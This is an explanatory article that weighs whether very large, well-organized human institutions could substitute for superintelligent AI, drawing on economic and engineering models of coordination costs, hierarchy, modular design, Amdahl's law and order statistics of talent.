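# Coordination costs and whether large human organizations could substitute for superintelligence

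## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Coordination costs are the time, delay and error that arise when people who share a piece of work have to inform, wait for and agree with one another. Economists study these costs because they help explain why firms stop growing. Many researchers expect superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work, to produce science and strategy that people could not produce soon, or at all. Coordination costs also bear on the newer question of whether very large groups of organized people could do the same work if humanity gave up such systems for good.

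The answer may matter a great deal. *Superintelligence*, a 2009 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that predates his better-known book of the same name, suggested that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops. If so, a society that renounced superintelligence would be giving up a very large supply of what it most lacks, and would have to get more out of the brains it has.

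Recent AI results also make the sacrifice easier to picture. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists feats that AI systems have already managed at high cost. One is a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Another is the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The report describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans, so today's organizations fall short by definition. It is still an open question how far people could get with organizations much larger, or much better run, than any that exist.

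### A live proposal

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, wants to make roughly this choice. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the online essay Keep The Future Human, Aguirre proposes to "close the Gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The proposal sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and capability. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is very capable but narrow. Under the proposal, a system that combines two of these properties needs careful management, and one that fully has all three should not be built.

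Everything else counts as "Tool AI", and Aguirre wants a lot of it, along with institutions to direct it. His plans include a national program of AI-aided science run jointly by American research agencies, and a large effort in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software has some property, such as a working off-switch.

Aguirre thinks humanity might lose surprisingly little this way. Nuclear physicists, and the biologists and chemists who work in medicine, would use powerful tools if they had them. Aguirre sees no need for a million digital geniuses in a server farm, because millions of living people have genius that AI could help bring out. Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer and that this is a real drawback, but replies that medical breakthroughs would be of little use to a world that AI had pushed into war or collapse.

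The plan forgoes superintelligence "at least for a while", so if some great benefit turns out to need it, people can wait until they know how to build it safely, which a permanent renunciation would not allow. The plan also combines people and machines, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, one reader claimed that a team of humans with ever better weak AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The second reader is right about the source of the intelligence, so the way to measure what organization itself contributes is to ask what more people, or better-organized people, would add with the same tools.

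### Three forms of superintelligence

Most of the vocabulary for this debate comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo's summary, in *Speed superintelligence*). Bostrom gives the example of a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

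A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. According to Leo and Pablo in *Collective superintelligence*, these minds must together far outperform any current thinking system across many very general domains. Companies, universities and nations are collective intelligences of a lesser kind. The argument over whether corporations are already superintelligent depends on whether they meet this condition.

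The third form is quality superintelligence. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, describe it as at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Such a mind could do intellectual work that humans cannot do at all. Bostrom illustrated this in a 1998 mailing-list message, *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI* (the initials stand for superintelligence and human intelligence), with the example that a dog's brain will not become equivalent to a human one, however much it is sped up.

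Organizations fall under collective superintelligence, and Bostrom took them seriously as a route to it. According to *SRG 4*, the improvements he had in mind were better communication channels, aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and better ways to pool information. Enhanced people, whose cognitive ability has been raised by genetic, medical or technical means, are a separate route in the same chapter.

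To show what numbers alone might do, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication and coordination technologies but a million times our population. Earth had about 7 billion people when Bostrom wrote, so MegaEarth has 7 quadrillion. If at least one in every 10 billion people is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's caliber, MegaEarth has at least 700,000 of them alive at the same time, along with vast numbers of people only slightly less gifted. New ideas would emerge very quickly, and Bostrom concludes that MegaEarth would be a collective superintelligence.

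How fast MegaEarth makes discoveries depends on the returns exponent λ as well as on its number of geniuses. The exponent is defined so that multiplying the number of researchers by *k* multiplies the rate of results by *k* to the power λ. If λ is 1, MegaEarth makes discoveries a million times as fast as Earth. At 0.5 the factor falls to a thousand, and at 0.2 to about sixteen. No real institution will grow a millionfold. For a tenfold expansion of the research workforce, which is ambitious but imaginable, an exponent of 0.5 gives a little over three times the results. The thought experiment therefore gives good reason to think that numbers could suffice in principle, but it does not establish the exponent, on which any practical plan depends.

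Bostrom also distinguishes between direct and indirect reach. The direct reach of a mind or system is what it can do itself, and its indirect reach also includes what it could do by first building something else. Any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two, so their indirect reaches are equal. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if it can eventually build a superintelligence. Direct reach depends on the problem, since a collective does best when the work splits easily and a fast mind does best when the work is a long chain of steps.

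An organization that has given up superintelligent AI is not allowed to match a superintelligence by building one. It must rely on what organized people can do directly, plus whatever they can gain through the things they may still build, such as narrow tools and better institutions.

### How shared work gains and loses

Division of labor means splitting a task into parts for different people, usually specialists. In a restaurant kitchen, one cook works the grill while another makes the desserts, and each becomes quicker and better at one station than a cook who runs between them. Dividing the work also creates coordination costs. Someone has to call out the orders, a finished steak goes cold before the sauce is ready, and sometimes a cook mishears and has to remake a dish.

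*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, uses numbers from a toy economy to illustrate both effects. A computer programmer working alone produces 3.6 units of output. Six programmers in one firm produce 5.0 each, because they can divide the work. Twelve in one firm produce only 4.8 each, so two firms of six do better than one of twelve. Mixing skills helps far more than adding people with the same skill. A firm of three programmers and three writers produces 13.8 units per person, because each group supplies the skill the other lacks. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not real-world measurements. What the paper calls competence raises output per person at every firm size, while coordination determines how output per person changes as the firm grows. Hiring more competent people therefore does not change the best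 size for a firm, and only better coordination increases it.

To explain why human coordination gets worse with size, the paper compares two people building a software product with twenty. The pair can keep the whole design in mind and resolve mismatches immediately. The twenty work in subteams, spend more of the day in meetings, lose meaning at each handoff, and begin to pursue their subteam's goals instead of the product's. Imas and colleagues attribute this to limits on human attention and memory, know-how that people cannot put into words, and individuals' private career interests. Better software might ease the limits on attention and memory, but it is less clear what it would do about career interests.

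Whether extra people help also depends on the task. A parallel task has parts that people can do at the same time while needing little from one another. For example, ten people can stuff a thousand envelopes in about a tenth of the time one person would take. In a serial task, each step needs the result of the step before. Bread dough has to rise before it is baked, so a second baker can make another loaf, but the first won't be ready any sooner. This difference is easy to overlook when people call a large organization productive, because it may produce many things without finishing any one of them faster.

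AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* gives examples on a larger scale. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such work breaks into many human-sized pieces. But no number of employees could program an operating system in one minute. Research includes both work that can be divided this way and work that can't. A laboratory can test a hundred compounds side by side, but its researchers may need to understand the results before they can choose the next hundred.

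### What would count as a substitute

"Approximating superintelligence" can mean at least three things, and an organization might manage one of them without the others.

The weakest standard for substitution is that human organizations eventually achieve the same results as a superintelligence. Bostrom considered almost this standard in the 1998 message, after another member of the list asked whether billions of humans with enough time and resources could match everything a superintelligence achieved. Bostrom answered that in principle they could, because people could simulate the superintelligence step by step if it is computable. But he added that its processing power might be so far beyond ours that calling it qualitatively superior would be the least misleading description.

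Humans could eventually reproduce a machine's computation, but too slowly for this to matter to anyone planning a research institute. Suppose a machine performs 10<sup>18</sup> elementary operations a second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers. Eight billion people, each doing one operation a second without sleep and losing no time in passing results around, would need about four years to reproduce one second of its work and about 340,000 years to reproduce a day of it. It is more useful to ask whether people would reach the same results by their own methods within a few generations, a delay that might be acceptable in pure mathematics.

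A stricter standard requires large organizations to achieve the same results as a superintelligence in comparable time. Coordination costs and serial tasks matter most under this standard. A treatment that arrives thirty years late does nothing for the patients who died waiting. Delay matters even more in strategy, where a good plan may be worthless once a rival has moved. When Aguirre grants that cures would take longer, he concedes that organized people with tools would fall short of this standard, at least in medicine. We need to find out how far short, because a delay of two years and a delay of two centuries call for different decisions.

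The remaining requirement is for results that no human could reach alone. A result can be out of one person's reach because it takes too much work, or because it takes a deeper insight than any human mind can manage. Organizations routinely produce results of the first kind, such as the modern smartphone, which nobody could design entirely alone in a lifetime. But quality superintelligence is supposed to solve problems of the second kind, and success with the first is only weak evidence that organizations could solve those too.

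Optimists about organizations think most valuable problems can be divided well enough that more people, better institutions and good tools could deliver nearly everything a superintelligence would, only later. Skeptics think that coordination costs cancel the gains from size and that a single mind has to put together the parts of the deepest problems, so beyond some point extra people add almost nothing.

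Nobody can populate MegaEarth to settle the question, so the evidence is indirect. Controlled experiments can measure process loss, the gap between what a group's members could achieve in principle and what the group achieves, though mostly on short tasks. Records of software projects, laboratories and whole scientific fields show whether output keeps up with headcount over years, if papers or lines of code are a fair measure of progress. Citation patterns suggest whether large teams open new directions or extend old ones. Histories of famous collaborations show what organization can do at its best, but they leave out most failures. Chess matches, forecasting tournaments and the performance of firms provide evidence about strategy and judgment, because events eventually show who was right. Teams of AI agents have recently allowed a comparison that no human study can offer, because researchers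 can run one copy of a model or a thousand, changing the size of the group while keeping its members' ability exactly the same.

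## Models of what communication costs as a group grows

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM computers, and became convinced that managers were wrong to measure work in man-months, a unit equal to one person's work for one month. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) explained that a project's cost depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress does not. People and months are interchangeable for picking cotton or reaping wheat, but not even approximately so for writing an operating system. This led to Brooks's law, which he offered as an outrageous oversimplification: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

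Brooks gave three causes. Newcomers need training, which takes other people away from finishing the job. A larger group spends more of its time communicating. Some tasks cannot be divided, so extra people have nothing useful to do.

In Brooks's example, three people plan to finish a job in four months, or twelve person-months of work, but the first month's work takes them two months. If they misjudged only that part, nine person-months of work remain with two months left. Finishing on time would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two to the original three. One of the original three spends the third month training the newcomers, while the other two complete two person-months of work. With one month left, the five trained people have at least seven person-months of work to do.

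Brooks concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined. Training alone doesn't account for this, because five people can do seven person-months of work in 1.4 months and finish after 4.4 months, whereas the original three would have finished after five. The rest of the delay has to come from redividing the work among five people instead of three, losing some finished work, and testing for longer. In this example, those losses have to reach three person-months before the extra people stop helping. How large they are in practice is an empirical question, and researchers have since looked for them in project records.

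Another obstacle is that some tasks cannot be divided among people. Debugging is largely serial, because programmers often have to fix one fault before they can find the next. Brooks set aside half of a project's schedule for testing. In his account, the serial part of a project determines how many months it takes, and the number of independent subtasks determines how many people can usefully work on it. A manager can run the project with fewer people over more months, but cannot always shorten the schedule by adding people. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, expresses a similar limit as a formula.

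### Counting the links

Communication costs grow faster than the group does. Each person in a group of *n* could talk to *n* − 1 others, but *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Three people make three pairs, four make six, ten make 45, and 10,000 make 49,995,000. Brooks adds that the problem is worse if people need to meet three or four at a time.

Suppose that everyone in a group of *n* people has to keep in touch with everyone else, and that keeping in touch with one colleague takes 1% of a person's working time. Each person then has 1 − 0.01(*n* − 1) of their time left, and the group does *n*(1 − 0.01(*n* − 1)) people's worth of work.

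| People | Pairs | Time left for work | Output, in people's worth of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 91% | 9.1 |
| 25 | 300 | 76% | 19.0 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 51% | 25.5 |
| 75 | 2,775 | 26% | 19.5 |
| 101 | 5,050 | 0% | 0 |

Output peaks near 50 people, who together do the work of about 25. A group of 75 produces barely more than a group of 25, and a group of 101 spends all its time communicating and produces nothing. The gain from adding each person shrinks well before the peak. The 26th person adds only half a person's work, because they spend a quarter of their time communicating and each of the 25 others loses another 1% of their own time.

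The returns exponent λ of such a group falls as the group grows, from about 0.9 at ten people to 0.7 at 25 and close to zero at 50. Someone who measured it only in small groups would therefore badly overestimate what a large one could do.

The 1% figure is invented, but other figures give a curve of the same shape. Halving the time each contact takes roughly doubles both the best group size and the output at that size. Better communication therefore helps a lot, but it cannot let everyone in a very large institution talk to everyone else. A person who spent twelve minutes a year with each of 9,999 colleagues would use up a 2,000-hour working year.

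### What a hierarchy saves and what it loses

Large organizations avoid this problem by limiting who talks to whom. If everyone in a 10,000-person organization except the head reports to one boss, there are 9,999 links, a five-thousandth of the number of possible pairs. If each manager has ten subordinates, nobody has more than eleven regular contacts. If each contact takes 1% of a person's time, communication takes up at most 11% of anyone's time.

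In a hierarchy, however, messages have further to travel. If each manager has ten subordinates, an organization of 10,000 people needs five levels, so a message between workers in different branches may have to go up four steps and down four. If each step takes a day, the message takes eight days. If each step keeps 90% of the content, 43% (0.9<sup>8</sup>) is left after eight steps.

The economist Oliver Williamson used losses of this kind in 1967 to explain why firms stop growing. According to *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), he drew on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and arguments along a chain by word of mouth. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some conclusions were reversed, though the participants might be quite satisfied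 that they had passed on everything important. In one chain, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and ended up with a recognizable cat.

Williamson assumed that a subordinate carries out only a fraction α of what a superior intends, and that these losses compound from level to level. If 90% of an instruction survives one step and 95% of that survives the next, 85.5% reaches the worker. He also pointed out that top managers who are already fully occupied can learn about new parts of a growing firm only by giving up detail about the old parts.

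These losses reduce total output less than one might expect. In Williamson's formula, each new level multiplies output by α times the number of subordinates per manager. With ten subordinates and an α of 0.9, a new level gives the firm ten times the workers and nine times the output, so output grows roughly as the number of workers raised to the power 0.95. A loss that small would be a minor concern for a giant research institute. Even if half of every instruction were lost at each level, ten times the workers would produce five times the output, an exponent of 0.7. Williamson's firms stop growing because the wage bill rises faster than output, but a government that badly wanted a cure or a theorem might be willing to pay that bill.

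The assumption that losses multiply is also disputed. In 1980 the economists Marris and Mueller argued that errors add up along the chain rather than multiply, and that effective monitoring can reduce them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, because a copy cannot be more faithful than the original. They are right about word of mouth, but organizations can also keep the original. An engineer eight steps away from whoever wrote a specification can still read it. Much of what gets lost was probably never written down, such as why the designers rejected an alternative.

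### When information arrives too late

Writing things down preserves their content, but someone still has to read and combine the documents before anyone can act on them. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) treated managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged an organization by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn incoming information into a decision.

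One clerk looking for the largest of 10,000 sales figures needs 9,999 comparisons, one after another. A large staff can compare the figures in pairs, then compare the winners in pairs, and so on until one figure is left. As Van Zandt (1994) explains in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, a survey of such models, this takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* rounds for *n* figures, or 14 rounds for 10,000. Doubling the number of figures adds one round, so delay grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. In Radner's model, reading each message also takes time, so a larger staff decides sooner but does more work in total. The efficient networks are still hierarchies, though irregular ones in which people of different ranks can report to the same manager.

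Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, add a benefit from specialization, because people absorb messages faster if they always deal with the same kind of message. Working together in a firm is efficient when this benefit outweighs the time people spend on one another's messages. The best networks are centralized, and managers delegate only when they have too much to do.

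The harm done by a delay of fourteen rounds depends on how fast things change in the meantime. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) models a firm that forecasts the total demand at *n* sales offices to decide how much to produce. The more reports the staff have to combine, the older most of the information in the forecast is. If demand at each office moves independently and old information becomes worthless, then under the paper's assumptions the benefit of information per office shrinks toward zero as the firm grows. In a comparison model where information may be costly to collect but takes no time to process, a large firm does as well per office as a small one, so the delay causes the loss.

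If a large firm copies what ten small firms do, it has ten forecasts, and adding them up takes time. If nobody adds them up, the large firm is in effect ten small firms with one owner. The economist Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1934 that coordination means comparing each decision with all the others, so every decision has to "pass through a single brain". Van Zandt and Radner show that a firm's size can have a limit even when any number of people share the processing.

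They also find that size helps when demand at every office follows a common trend plus some noise, because one forecast then serves all the offices and a larger firm can spread its cost over more of them. Mathematics is closer to this case, since a theorem serves everyone who needs it and does not go out of date. Delay should therefore matter less for a large mathematical institute than for a military staff, whose information may be wrong by the time it reaches the top.

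Organizations can also reduce the harm from delay by letting lower levels decide. The formulas in Van Zandt's 1994 survey imply that a head office allocating resources directly to 1,024 shops uses information 14 periods old. If it delegates to 32 divisions of 32 shops each, the divisions use information nine periods old, but the head office's own figures, which now come through the divisions, are 18 periods old. In *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, Van Zandt finds that such delegation allows larger hierarchies but still leaves a limit on their size. The best hierarchy is smaller when conditions change faster.

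### The best size for a team

The models of links and delay mostly leave out the main reason to have many people, which is that they can specialize. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, weigh this gain against the cost of coordinating the specialists. They think that coordination costs usually limit the division of labor before the size of the market does, whereas Adam Smith thought market size was the main limit. They point to Smith's own example of a pin factory. England had several pin factories, which would have had reason to merge and specialize further if market size had been the limit, but they stayed separate.

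In their model, a team must perform a range of tasks to make its product, and the task with the lowest output limits the total. All workers start out identical. In a team of *n* people, each takes on 1/*n* of the tasks, and people who concentrate on fewer tasks get better at them. The benefit per member, *B*(*H*, *n*), therefore rises with *n*. It also rises with general knowledge, *H*.

The coordination cost per member, *C*(*n*), also rises with team size. Members who receive a smaller share of the output have more reason to shirk, and each specialist whose part is indispensable can hold out for better terms. More specialists also means more chances for misleading messages and missing parts. Net output per member is then:

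*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*)

Enlarging the team is worthwhile as long as another member adds more to the benefit *B* than to the cost *C*. The best size is where the two additions are equal, provided that growing further would add more to cost than to benefit. If the whole market joins the team before that point, the size of the market limits the team, as Smith said.

In a worked example, Becker and Murphy set the benefit per member of a team of *n* people at *Kn*<sup>θ</sup>, where *K* rises with knowledge and technology, and the cost per member at *cn*<sup>β</sup>, with β greater than θ. Net output per member is then highest at a team size of (θ*K*/β*c*)<sup>1/(β−θ)</sup>. With the illustrative values θ = 0.5, β = 1, *K* = 1 and *c* = 0.05, the best size is 100, and each member has a benefit of 10, a cost of 5 and a net output of 5. At 400 members, costs would cancel the entire benefit.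 Doubling *K* raises the best size to 400 and net output per member to 20. Halving *c* also raises the best size to 400, but raises net output per member only to 10.

The best size grows with knowledge because specialists gain more from concentrating on a task when there is more to know about it. Becker and Murphy estimate that at most 15% of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75% of American physicians around 1990. Coordination costs explain why specialization has not gone further. Most pediatricians do not specialize in one disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to take a sick child to several doctors. Specialization is more common for childhood cancers and liver diseases, which take extensive knowledge to detect and treat.

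This seems to conflict with the result from Imas and colleagues that more competent staff do not change the best size of a firm. The two models treat coordination costs differently. Becker and Murphy assume that knowledge raises the benefit but does not change the cost. But if coordination takes up working hours, more productive people give up more output for each hour they spend in a meeting. Doubling both *K* and *c* in the example leaves the best size at 100. Whether more capable people can work in larger teams therefore depends on whether they also need less time to coordinate.

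The formula gives the best size for one team, and a country can have many teams. A team in this model can also span many firms, as it does in the making of a pencil. Becker and Murphy credit the economist Friedrich Hayek with explaining that prices let people use one another's specialized knowledge without learning it. Researchers can rely less on prices, because most scientific results have no price.

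### Passing hard problems upward

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, Garicano (2000) starts from the cost of finding someone who knows how to solve a given problem. A hierarchy reduces this cost by giving people one place to take any problem they cannot handle. Production workers learn to solve the easiest or most common problems, and specialized problem solvers above them handle the rest.

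Suppose that 1,000 technicians each get ten problems a day and can solve 90% of them. They pass the other 1,000 problems to 100 colleagues, who also get ten a day each and solve 90%. The last 100 problems go to ten experts. Only the experts have to learn how to solve the rarest 1% of problems, and they use that knowledge all day. If every technician had to learn it, each would use it about once every ten days.

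Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, report that economists have used this idea to study wage inequality, offshoring and the growth of firms, and that the empirical research, though still new, has so far supported many of its main implications. Research institutions could use such a hierarchy to keep routine problems away from their best people. It would help less with unsolved problems, because the people at the top may not know the answers either.

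### Modular design and good management

A columnist in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that Brooks's law describes only bad management. The columnist concedes that thirty programmers cannot do a month's work in a day, but says a manager who adapts the organization as it grows can add people, and can even rescue a failing project by doing so. The columnist also comes close to defining a good manager as one to whom the law does not apply, which makes the claim hard to test. Brooks also thought organization was useful. *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1995), a later review of the book's claims, restates his view that the purpose of organization is to reduce how much people need to communicate.

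Modular design is a powerful way to do this. Designers divide a product into parts that connect through fixed interfaces, as a plug fits a socket, so people working on one part don't need to know how the others work inside. The computer scientist David Parnas argued for hiding the inner workings of each part of a program from everyone except its own programmers. Brooks called this a recipe for disaster in 1975, but by 1995 Parnas had fully persuaded him. IBM data that Brooks cites suggest that the effect on productivity is large, with programmers writing between 1,500 and 10,000 lines of code a year depending on how much the parts of the system interacted.

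If 10,000 people work in 1,000 separate teams of ten, the number of pairs who need to communicate falls from 49,995,000 to 45,000. At a loss of 1% per contact, each team does the work of 9.1 people, and all the teams together do the work of 9,100. Twice as many teams would do twice as much work, a returns exponent of 1, as long as there are enough separate modules for them to work on.

Modular design almost completely solves the problem in the pair-counting model. It also weakens Williamson's argument, because fewer messages have to travel through the hierarchy, and it reduces training, because newcomers have less to learn. In Becker and Murphy's model, good design and good management lower the coordination cost and so raise the best team size, but a limit remains. Neither remedy makes a serial task parallel or removes the delay that Van Zandt and Radner studied, which occurs when a decision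 depends on combining information from every part.

Even modular organizations need some communication between modules. IBM's System/360, a family of computers from the 1960s, is the classic example of successful modular design. Before it, changing a critical part such as the processor meant designing a whole new computer. IBM gave each module to an autonomous team, but also set up a central office to make sure the modules worked together. *Organizing Modular Production* (Matouschek, Powell and Reich, 2025) models a firm that must decide who should tell whom about local conditions when every link is costly. In a 2021 draft, Matouschek and colleagues show that communicating only within modules is best under rather narrow conditions. There must not be too many modules, and none of them can be too large or need too much internal coordination. Otherwise, the firm does better with some communication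 across modules, starting with the most tightly knit ones. An institution that grows by adding modules will therefore probably need more links between them at some point.

People also have to work out what the modules should be. MacDuffie (2013) cites studies in which people communicated intensively before modules and standard interfaces existed, and the modules often resulted from close collaboration. Computer engineers can usually name the main parts of a computer before they start, whereas researchers working on an unsolved problem may not know what its parts are. Until they find out, they cannot use modular design to reduce how much they need to communicate.

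## Why some deep problems resist division

An aircraft manufacturer can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. The engineers know in advance that an airliner needs wings, engines and controls, so they can divide the work. A game of Go is much harder to divide, because each move depends on the whole board. If the same company had to win one, it would do best to let its strongest player play. Colleagues might catch an occasional blunder, but the company would play little better than its best member and would still lose to a much stronger player.

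Skeptics about organizations distinguish tasks that can be divided among specialists from tasks that can't. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, the video maker Robert Miles contrasts designing a rocket with playing the strategy game StarCraft. He explains that specialists in engines, aerodynamics and avionics together know more than any one person could, but each is still only as good as a human expert in that subject. The rocket company's intelligence is therefore superhuman in breadth but not in any single subject, and breadth doesn't help with a task that nobody can divide. Miles suspects that business strategy is such a task, since companies that outsmart their rivals usually have a few unusually smart decision-makers. The skeptics' favorite example is Garry Kasparov's win at chess against thousands of people voting on their moves.

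Employees can often see a better plan than the one their company is following. Companies can pool their employees' forecasts, for example by letting them bet on whether a product will ship on time. But nobody knows how to combine the strategic judgment of a thousand people into a better plan than the best strategist among them could make alone.

Organizations also cannot think faster than their members. Miles separates throughput, the amount of work a system finishes in a given time, from latency, the time one item takes to pass through it. A disk sent by post can carry far more data per day than a slow internet connection, but the first byte takes days to arrive. Large companies are like the disk. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of another part of Bostrom's book, gives the example of a shop where someone steals chewing gum. An employee can react as fast as anyone else would,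 but the company's collective thinking went into its training and procedures months or years earlier. An organization can therefore respond quickly and well to events it has foreseen, but for anything else it depends on whichever employee is present.

### How a little serial work limits the whole

Amdahl's law shows how serial work limits the speed gained by adding processors. The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) was arguing against building computers out of many processors, and he estimated that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as moving data around. This work apparently had to run in sequence, so even if engineers cut it by half or somewhat more, it would limit the whole machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor.

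Amdahl's paper contains no equation. The usual formula, which appears in Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, takes *s* as the fraction of the work that is serial and *N* as the number of processors, or workers:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

| Workers | Speed-up if 10% is serial | Speed-up if 1% is serial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91.0 |
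| No limit | 10 | 100 |

Suppose one person would need 100 years for a job, and 10 of those years are steps that must be done in sequence. A thousand workers could finish the other 90 years of work in about a month, so the whole job would take about ten years and a month. Hiring another million people could save at most that month. This is the best case, because the calculation assumes that coordination takes no time.

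Gustafson objected that people rarely use more processors to run the same problem. At Sandia National Laboratories, three physics programs with a serial share of 0.4 to 0.8% achieved speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on 1,024 processors, where Amdahl's formula gives only about 110 to 200. The users had run larger problems on the larger machine, such as simulations with finer grids, and the serial part had hardly grown. If serial work takes 10% of the time on the large machine, a thousand processors do 900 times as much work as one processor could in the same time.

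A medical institute with a thousand laboratories can work on hundreds of diseases at once, and Gustafson's formula describes its total output well. Amdahl's formula applies to how long a patient must wait for one particular cure. An institution could therefore come close to a superintelligence in the number of problems it solves while remaining decades behind on any one of them.

The serial share of research is hard to estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligence, thinks it is large. He points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, which Yudkowsky takes as a sign that its most valuable discoveries depended on others it had yet to make. Another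 researcher, Carl Shulman, replied that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. Yudkowsky also notes that most laboratories close at night, so equipment cannot be their bottleneck, whereas astronomers schedule every minute on a large telescope. These observations suggest where the limit lies but don't give a value for *s*.

The share of work that must be done in sequence can also change. The economist Phil Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. But with an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many improvements at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*,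 calls such tools parallelization technology and argues that the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to use them all at once. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer. If so, today's institutions could still gain a lot from growing, though Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit on useful parallel work rises.

### The best of many attempts

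A group facing a task it cannot divide can still let everyone try and keep the best result. How much this helps depends on how ability varies. If it follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the expected ability of the best of *N* people, in standard deviations above the mean, is

*E*(*N*) = *N* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> φ(*x*) d*x*

where φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, Φ(*x*) is the chance that one person falls below *x*, and the integral runs over all values of *x*. This is a special case of a formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives for the expected value at any rank. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a shortcut that works for samples of up to 100 million: (0.2069 ln(ln *N*) + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>.

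The best of a thousand people is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million 4.9, and the best of a billion 6.1. On an IQ-style scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, these are scores of about 149, 173 and 191. The first thousand people therefore raise the top score more than the next billion do. Even on MegaEarth, Bostrom's imaginary planet with a million times our population, the best person would be only about 8.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 6.4 on Earth. MegaEarth would have a vast number of people at Newton's level but hardly anyone far above it.

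Miles applied the same model to ideas instead of people, with a mean quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of a thousand ideas should then score about 165. Miles reports about 135, which would fit a standard deviation of about 11. The gains from adding more ideas shrink in the same way whichever figure is right.

The result depends heavily on the bell curve, whose tails are very thin. If the chance of an idea being worth more than *v* instead fell in proportion to 1/*v*<sup>2</sup>, a thousand times as many attempts would make the best idea about 32 times as valuable. Ability could follow a bell curve while the value of discoveries has a tail like this, since a slightly better idea sometimes opens up a whole field. A standard deviation of ability also doesn't measure how many more problems a person can solve.

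In the model, attempts are also independent, but researchers who went to the same universities and read the same journals tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variation in the quality of attempts is common to the whole group, the best of a thousand attempts is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.2. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

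Finally, someone has to recognize the best attempt. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, a commentator thought the program's 37th move in one game was a mistake, but Miles says it more or less won the game. He argues that a company playing Go would have rejected the move even if an employee had suggested it. A group can therefore use only ideas whose merit its decision-makers can see, unless it has an easy way to test them. Testing a chemical catalyst may take an afternoon, but once a general has tested a war plan by carrying it out, it is too late to choose another.

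### Ideas that have to meet in one mind

Choosing the best attempt doesn't help if nobody knows enough to have the idea. Suppose an insight needs ten ingredients, such as an odd measurement, an obscure theorem and a technique from another field, and each researcher has a one-in-ten chance of knowing any given ingredient. Together, a hundred researchers will almost certainly know all ten. But the chance that a particular researcher knows all ten is one in 10 billion, so even if everyone on Earth were a researcher, we should expect fewer than one such person. If each researcher knew twice as much, the expected number who know all ten would rise about a thousandfold, as it would if there were a thousand times as many researchers.

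Even if the hundred researchers talk to one another, they may not know what to ask. The person with the odd measurement doesn't know that the theorem matters, and the person who knows the theorem has never seen the measurement. If they all read out everything they know, someone would still have to notice which ten of several thousand facts belong together.

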